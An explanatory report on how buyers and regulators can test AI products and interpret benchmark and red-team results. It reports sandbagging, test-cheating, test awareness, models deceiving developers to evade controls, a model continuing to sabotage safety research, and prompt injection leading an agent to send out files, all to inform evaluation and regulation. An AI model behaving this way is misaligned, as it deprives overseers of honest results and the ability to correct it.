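Some firms have built their own tests. Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relationships, made an internal benchmark for that work, according to Fortune. TechTarget advises companies to build test sets from their own policy documents, contracts and emails, with names removed, and to have business staff score the results.

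### A trial on the buyer's own work

The tasks should be recent, private and typical. A software team could randomly choose 250 changes it finished in the past few months and restore the code to its state before each one. It would have to remove the later version history, or an agent could copy the answer. Choosing only tasks with good tests would repeat SWE-bench's bias toward small, tidy fixes, so the sample should include vague requests and changes that nobody wrote tests for.

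OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office to federal agencies, has two rules that private buyers could adopt. Agencies' independent evaluations must use data the agency defines, which should be inaccessible to the vendor and as similar as possible to the data the system will handle in use. Contracts must also bar vendors from training commercially available AI on an agency's non-public data without the agency's consent. Buyers have to send their test tasks to a hosted product to evaluate it, so the second rule matters as much as the first.

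The buyer should test the whole product as staff will use it, with the same subscription, settings, tools and permissions. If the buyer is comparing two products, both must start from identical copies of the code. A cheap alternative is also worth including, because a trial of an elaborate product alone can't show whether a simpler one does better. Stephanie Jarmak's *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a test in which a plain set-up beat one with extra search tools on both score and score per dollar.

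Another of Jarmak's tests shows why each product needs several attempts. One configuration led another by 0.054 in average score, largely because of a 0.300 lead on one task. When she ran both three times on the same five tasks, the overall lead fell to 0.0035 and the lead on that task disappeared. She recommends at least three runs, and deciding beforehand how large a difference would change the choice. A trial too small to detect that difference can't settle the choice.

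The people who will maintain the work should review it without being told which product produced it, though an experienced reviewer may still recognize a product's style. Mixing in some changes made by colleagues, as METR did with its maintainers, shows how often the reviewers reject acceptable human work.

The team should also record how it works without AI. The UK government's *Guidance on the impact evaluation of AI interventions* advises precisely documenting the usual process before introducing the new one. Once everyone is using the product, the team can no longer measure how long the old process took.

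Finally, the buyer should set aside perhaps 50 of the 250 tasks to compare later versions with the current one. Running a task on a hosted product reveals it to the host, so the buyer should replace used tasks with newer ones. The contract should also cover failed updates. OMB encourages agencies to require that new versions meet performance standards before release, or that the vendor restore the old version if they don't. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Evaluation tips*, a checklist for public buyers, also recommends including rollback procedures in contracts.

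### Working out which product did better

Suppose two products, A and B, each attempt every one of the other 200 tasks three times, and a task counts as a success if reviewers accept at least two of the three results. Both products succeed on 110 tasks and both fail on 46. Only A succeeds on 30, and only B succeeds on 14. A therefore succeeds on 70% of the tasks and B on 62%.

McNemar's test, a standard method for paired pass-or-fail results, uses only the 44 tasks on which the products differ:

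McNemar statistic = (A alone − B alone)² ÷ (A alone + B alone) = (30 − 14)² ÷ 44 ≈ 5.8

If the products were equally good, chance would produce a statistic at least this large about 2% of the time (p ≈ 0.02). A is probably better on this kind of work, but the size of its lead is uncertain. The 95% interval around the 8-point gap runs from about 2 to 14 points.

The number of tasks limits how small a lead the trial can detect. With 44 disagreements in 200 tasks, a lead must be at least 14 tasks, or 7 percentage points, to pass the usual 5% significance threshold. At the same rate of disagreement, a 3-point lead would pass only if the trial had more than 900 tasks.

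The buyer has to combine the three attempts at each task into one result before running the test. Attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so counting all 600 attempts as separate tasks would make the finding look far more certain than it is.

A better success rate may still not be worth the price. For work that people check before accepting it, a useful measure is:

cost per accepted change = (run cost + review cost) ÷ acceptance rate

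If a product costs $1 per attempt, each review costs $20, and reviewers accept half the changes, then 100 attempts cost $2,100 and produce 50 accepted changes, at $42 each. With the same review cost, a product that costs $5 per attempt and gets 70% of its changes accepted costs about $36 per accepted change. The second product is cheaper per accepted change as long as it costs less than $9.40 per attempt.

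The result depends on the cost of review. At $9 per review, the two products cost the same per accepted change, and below that the $1 product is cheaper. A team that checks work mostly with automated tests might therefore choose differently from one that has senior engineers read every line.

The formula leaves out the cost of redoing rejected work. If a person does each failed task by hand for $100, the average cost per task is $71 with the first product and $55 with the second, compared with $100 without AI. The formula also leaves out bugs in accepted changes, so the buyer should check for them a few months later and add the cost of fixing them.

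### Testing safety on the deployed product

The product a company buys may have different filters from the service tested for a safety leaderboard, and it often has tools that weren't part of the test. A hidden instruction that would only spoil a chatbot's answer could make an agent with access to email send out a customer's file.

A reseller may also have altered the product. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) lets agencies ask vendors that didn't develop the model about filters, standing instructions or extra training they have added. Each of these can change how the product responds to an attack, so the developer's results may no longer apply.

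Buyers can test the product in a copy of their own systems, with dummy accounts and invented customer files. Testers plant instructions in emails and documents, give the agent ordinary work, and check whether it moves any file it should have left alone. The copy needs to be closed off from live systems, since agents in such tests have sometimes reached real ones. Testers should also include harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a security team's question about a virus.

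Few buyers can match a specialist's attacks, so they will also depend on the vendor's red-team report. Launch material may not contain one. TechTarget notes that xAI published leading math and coding scores with Grok 4 but didn't discuss safeguards against misuse. A useful report should state:

- which version of the product the testers attacked, with which filters, tools and permissions, and how it differs from the one on sale;
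- which harmful goals they tried, who chose them, and which kinds of harm they left out;
- which attacks they used, how many attempts they made per goal, how many hours they spent, and whether they adapted to the product's replies;
- who or what judged success, and how often people disagreed with those verdicts when they checked a sample;
- the results for each kind of harm, with the worst failures described and the share of harmless requests refused;
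- what the vendor changed afterwards, and whether it tested the changes against new attacks.

A vendor that says only "Our product blocked 99% of attacks" has provided almost none of this information. A vendor may reasonably refuse to share working attacks, but it can supply everything else on the list and let an independent tester see the attacks in confidence.

### What governments tell their own buyers

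An April 2025 memo from the US Office of Management and Budget says agencies must test products "to the greatest extent practicable" when evaluating proposals. It also requires contracts to let agencies keep evaluating a product after they buy it, for example every three or six months. The vendor may run those tests itself if the agency watches closely and gets enough detail to reproduce the results where practicable. The memo doesn't cover intelligence agencies or AI used in national security systems.

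OMB's December 2025 memo deals more directly with published scores, though its main purpose is to enforce an executive order on ideological bias. Agencies must ask vendors of language models for model, system or data cards, which often contain benchmark scores. They may also ask for scores on bias, helpfulness, honesty or accuracy, and for information about red teaming used to find biased output. Neither memo names a particular benchmark or sets a minimum score.

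In October 2026, the Pentagon issued contract templates based on the December memo. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*, officials may ask for information about a model's evaluations and safeguards, depending on the risk of the intended use. A contractor has 15 business days to respond to a written notice about an output that seems to break the rules.

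The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, has a contract clause for language models that took effect on October 19, 2026. It applies when a model is a material feature of the purchase and handles government data directly (Mondaq, *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements*, 2026). The government may run automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors it chooses (FedScoop, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contractors have seven days to report a material change that significantly weakens safeguards or performance. For agents, they must also provide a summary of the recorded steps (MeriTalk, *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*), which helps a buyer find out why a task failed.

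*How do we test and assure AI in government* (2025), from the UK government's digital office, CDDO, introduced a testing framework that departments can adapt. The framework, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, separates evaluating a model from testing the whole system, including its data flows and user interface. Under it, teams should test more where more is at stake and run new tests whenever the model changes. They set their own performance targets. In one illustration, a model reaches 92% accuracy against a target of 90%, but other teams don't have to use that target.

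In May 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the UK government had assessed the use of red-team requirements in public purchasing. The minister's reply, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), cited EN 304 223, an international standard that sets baseline security requirements for AI developers and deployers.

Leaving benchmark thresholds out of purchasing rules is sensible. A rule written in March 2026 that required a certain score on SWE-Bench Pro would have relied on a test that OpenAI disowned in July. The drawback is that the word "practicable" gives agencies a lot of discretion, and a busy agency could decide that a vendor's demonstration was all it could manage.

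### Buyers who can't run a trial

For a small firm, a full trial may cost more than it saves. Running the products that cost $42 and $36 per accepted change on 200 tasks and reviewing the results would cost about $9,200, even with one attempt per task. The better choice saves a little over $6 per accepted change, so the trial would pay for itself after about 1,500 changes. A company that accepts 10,000 changes a year would recover the cost in about two months, but one that accepts 500 would need about three years, and both products will be out of date by then.

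Such a firm can reasonably use public scores to choose a product if the same evaluator tested the products in similar set-ups. A gap of 20 points or more on varied coding tasks is a good reason to prefer the higher-scoring product. If the gap is under 5 points, the firm should treat the products as equal and choose on price or on how easy it is to switch to another product later. A high score on a well-audited benchmark also suggests that a product can handle small, clearly described fixes, but it doesn't justify letting the product work unchecked.

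Buyers should weigh safety results differently. If testers can easily break a product's safeguards, even a small buyer should take that seriously, but a good result is much weaker evidence than a bad one.

Even ten of the firm's own tasks can catch a bad mismatch. A product that succeeds 80% of the time would fail six or more of ten independent tasks less than 1% of the time, so a result that poor means something is wrong, perhaps with the set-up. Ten tasks are too few to rank good products, because a product that succeeds 70% of the time will tie or beat one that succeeds 80% of the time in about 40% of such tests.

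A small buyer can also limit the harm from its mistakes by paying monthly, starting with work that is easy to undo, and recording the cost and outcome of every change. After a few months, that record will be a better guide to the product's value to the firm than any leaderboard. Until then, small firms could share the cost of a trial with others that do similar work. OMB forbids contracts that would stop a federal agency from sharing test results internally, but that rule doesn't help small private firms.

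## How much weight regulators should give the scores

For a regulator looking for dangerous abilities, a score that is too low is a bigger risk than one that is too high, because a model that could help with a cyberattack may escape scrutiny. A buyer loses most when a score overstates what a product can do.

Suppose a law requires closer study of any model that solves at least 50% of the tasks on a hacking benchmark, and nobody has noticed that 30% of the tasks are impossible. Then:

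expected score = (1 − share of impossible tasks) × success rate on sound tasks

A model that can do 65% of the sound tasks will score about 46% (0.7 × 65) and avoid the study. It would have to do 71% of them to reach the trigger. The fault matters more to a regulator with a fixed cutoff than to a buyer comparing products, who might never notice it because it lowers every product's score by the same proportion.

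The 30% matches OpenAI's estimate of the share of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks that are broken, although some of those tasks had lenient tests, which raise scores. In the same audit, OpenAI warned that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, a developer's arguments that a model is safe enough to release. OpenAI uses its evaluation results in deployment decisions, so a fault in a coding benchmark can affect which models it releases and with what safeguards.

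### What the rules ask for

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a class that includes any model with "high impact capabilities". Under Article 51, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, evaluators judge those capabilities with appropriate technical tools, including benchmarks. The Act doesn't specify a benchmark or a score, but it presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The European Commission can also designate a model itself, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act.

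Recital 111, part of the Act's official explanatory notes, states that benchmarks used this way should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and systemic risk. A score that moves 15 points when the evaluator changes the scaffold would probably not meet that standard.

Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents, according to the compliance summary *EU AI Act*. A more detailed voluntary code of practice covers risks such as cyber offense and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Companies that sign it agree to test for these risks and report to the European Commission's AI Office, but they define the risk levels themselves.

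The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a law on advanced models, also leaves the thresholds to developers. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework describing how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. When these developers release a model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators.

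The company must follow its own framework and may not make materially false statements about it. Violations can cost up to $1 million each, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). But a company that sets a lax threshold, describes it honestly and keeps to it seems to satisfy the law.

SB 53 treats test results and real events differently. If a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, and the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, the developer must report it unless it happened in an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior. This exception lets developers run harsh tests without filing an incident report each time, but it leaves the public dependent on the developer's own summary of the results.

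New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with California's and Illinois's laws, all built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

US federal guidance covers how to run a test but not what score to require. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a January 2026 draft, NIST AI 800-2, with voluntary practices for choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting results. NIST says these evaluations can't meet every objective but can be particularly useful when time, expertise or money is short.

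| Rule or guidance | Score threshold | Tests | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | None; uses computing power | Required for models with systemic risk | Mostly to authorities |
| EU code of practice | None; signatories define risk levels | Signatories agree to run them | Mostly to the AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | None; developers set their own | Those in the developer's framework | Public summaries of assessments and results |
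| New York's RAISE Act | None | Those in the developer's framework | Safety frameworks and incidents |
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | None | Voluntary | Voluntary |

Thresholds based on computing power are easy to check, and a developer knows before training starts whether a model will cross one. But they measure the computing power used to train a model rather than what the model can do. As developers learn to train more capable models with the same computing power, a dangerous model could stay below the threshold.

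### What government testers add

Under all of these rules, developers do most of the testing of their own models. Government institutes can provide a second measurement, and they have less reason to want a particular result.

In the United States, this work falls to CAISI, the testing center at NIST, which evaluates leading models in partnership with the companies that make them. CAISI searched its own evaluation logs for cheating and published the results, which showed unearned successes in a small share of the logs. The true share could be higher, because reviewers find only the cheating they recognize. Even so, a regulator learns more from a score that has been checked for cheating than from one that hasn't.

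Regulators should read good and bad results differently. In the UK AI Security Institute's April 2026 test of whether models would continue sabotaging safety research, Mythos Preview sometimes did, which is enough to justify asking Anthropic what it had done about it. Opus 4.7 never did, but the institute warned about models' awareness of being tested, so a regulator couldn't have cleared the model on that result.

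Official guidance is most limited for tests like this one. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government institutes, does not cover red teaming, agent evaluations or how to interpret results, though it refers readers to other documents on agent evaluations. A regulator worried about hacking or sabotage needs guidance on all three.

NIST is also starting a program that tests models on data they can't have seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. This would prevent a model from passing with remembered answers. The program will begin with models that interpret images and text, so it won't immediately help regulators assess dangerous abilities in agents.

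### The argument over fixed thresholds

With a fixed score threshold, every company would know in advance what the law requires. Inspectors could rerun the test, and a court could see whether a company had complied. All companies would also face the same threshold, whereas under SB 53 two developers with equally capable models can set different thresholds and reach different conclusions about the same risk.

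Critics reply that any number written into law will soon be out of date. AEI argues that AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow, so regulation should start with mandatory transparency. For example, a rule triggered by a score of 50% on SWE-Bench Pro would have applied to no model at first, but eight months later the best score was 30 points above that threshold.

Companies would also have a reason to game the test. If a high score brought extra duties, a developer could lower its score by using a plain scaffold, allowing few attempts or stopping the run early. The model might also underperform on purpose. If a high score brought permission to sell, the developer would instead train on similar tasks and publish its best run. A rule therefore needs to specify the set-up as well as the score, and for dangerous abilities the set-up should let the model perform as well as it can.

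The Commission's own researchers are among those who warn against trusting benchmarks too much. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues reviewed about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024 and grouped the criticisms under nine headings, including poor documentation, weak construct validity and gaming. They want regulators to examine benchmarks as closely as the models being tested. They deliberately collected critical work, so their review can't show how common these faults are, but it does show that the EU can't assume a well-known benchmark is sound.

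*Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, another study for the Commission, proposes combining many benchmarks into one measure of capability, so that a single broken or saturated benchmark would distort the result less. It would use the same principal-component method that Ren and colleagues used to study safety scores. A fault common to many benchmarks, such as a weak scaffold, would still lower the combined score.

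The EU's definition also partly solves the problem of ageing. It ties high-impact capabilities to the most advanced models, so the standard rises as those models improve. But the standard shouldn't rise for some dangers, because a model that can help someone make a weapon remains just as dangerous after competitors overtake it. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* suggests a "dual trigger" that adds safety benchmarks to the capability measure. This would help regulators distinguish a capable model with strong safeguards from an equally capable one with weak safeguards, if the safety tests measure what they are supposed to.

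### A trigger for closer study

The evidence best supports using a score to decide which models deserve a closer look. A false alarm then costs some testers' time, whereas a missed warning could cost far more. A study is worth its cost when:

chance of harm without a study × chance that the study prevents it × size of the harm > cost of the study

Suppose a study costs $2 million and has an even chance of preventing $1 billion in damage, SB 53's damage threshold for a catastrophic risk. The study pays for itself on average if the chance of that damage is above 0.4%. A benchmark doesn't have to be very accurate to give regulators reason to think the chance is that high.

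This is a reason to set the trigger low. If the regulator in the earlier example learned of the impossible tasks, it could lower the trigger from 50% to 35%. But on a test of 731 tasks, a model with an expected score of exactly 35% would fall below the trigger about half the time by chance. To catch that model 95% of the time, the regulator would have to set the trigger at about 32%. NIST has published a statistical method, tried on 22 models and three benchmarks, that often estimates this kind of uncertainty more precisely than current techniques do.

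Testers are scarce, so a regulator can't set the trigger for a study low enough to catch everything. It can instead use several triggers, any one of which should be enough: a benchmark score, the amount of computing power, an unusual jump over the previous model, a serious incident or a credible warning from an employee. A model that sets off none of them should not be certified as safe on that basis, because a low score may reflect a bad test or a model that was holding back.

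### A minimum bar

A regulator can also use tests to identify models that are clearly below an acceptable standard. FAR.AI proposed such a standard, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, alongside its leaderboard. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the standard lists attacks that a leading model should withstand and relies entirely on defenses that other developers already use. A company whose model fails therefore can't easily argue that nobody knows how to do better.

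FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI, use it to direct limited testing budgets, or refer to it in international agreements. In its own tests, FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for two models and none for two others, which gives some support for such a standard. A regulator can act on a difference that large without a precise attack success rate, as long as a second team can reproduce a jailbreak and an expert confirms that the replies are dangerous.

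Turning the proposal into law would take more work. Companies are entitled to know what they must comply with, but a developer with the full list of test prompts could pass by blocking little more than those prompts. A regulator could publish the kinds of attack it will use, keep the exact prompts secret, and, if a company fails, show it which attacks worked. The company could then fix the weakness and retake the test with new prompts.

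Regulators should also define failure carefully. An attack that gets instructions for 70% of requests about biological weapons would fall short of FAR.AI's cutoff for a universal jailbreak, but few regulators would accept a model that allowed it. The cutoff should be lower for the most serious harms. The test should also include harmless requests, or a developer could pass by making its model refuse everything.

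A standard based on common practice doesn't require any defense against an attack that every developer has neglected. FAR.AI intends to raise the standard as attacks and defenses change, and says that passing it doesn't certify a model as secure. A law that adopted the standard would have to keep both the updates and the disclaimer. If the standard stayed fixed, developers could eventually advertise that a model had passed even though any careful attacker could get around its defenses.

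### Why a score can't prove safety

No current score can prove that a model is safe. Testers try only a small share of the possible attacks, and a model may behave well because it detects that it is being tested. Some risks also depend on facts that no outside test can reveal, such as how a company uses its unreleased models, so regulators need evidence from inside the company to assess them.

METR's November 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic shows what such access can provide. METR worked on it for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing use, staff surveys and internal documents, and conducted about 15 interviews. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI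 in 2027* quotes METR acknowledging that its understanding of possible bottlenecks to further progress changed several times as it received more detailed information. A reviewer with only the first batch of data might have reached a different conclusion.

Access also let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In its public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research less than twofold. In the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Anthropic's public wording was defensible, but "about 2" would have been more informative.

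That gap matters because companies act on thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR later estimated that progress in benchmark scores had accelerated by a factor of 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If a rule took effect at a factor of 2, no one could tell from this estimate whether it applied, and a company judging its own case could choose the answer that suited it.

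Outside reviewers can also catch weak arguments. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and questions that were too coarse.

The public still has to take much of the November assessment on trust. Anthropic could redact any non-public information. In return, METR says it could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and in a few cases it withheld information from METR altogether.

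Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. That is a good reason to keep the details from competitors but a much weaker one to keep them from a government that can protect secrets.

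METR's independence also has limits. It is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, but the companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. Anthropic invited the review, so it could decline the next one. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) favors having companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims.

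SB 53 partly addresses this. A developer that redacts a document the law requires it to publish must describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. These duties don't extend to a voluntary review like METR's.

According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, a delay meant to give the auditing industry time to grow. The legislature dropped the requirement. Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, has predicted that audit requirements could return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

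Under the proposed audits, auditors would have checked only whether companies followed their own safety protocols. To judge risk, auditors would also have to assess whether the protocols and thresholds were any good, and they would need the unredacted evidence. Even then, the answer might be unclear. METR reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it.
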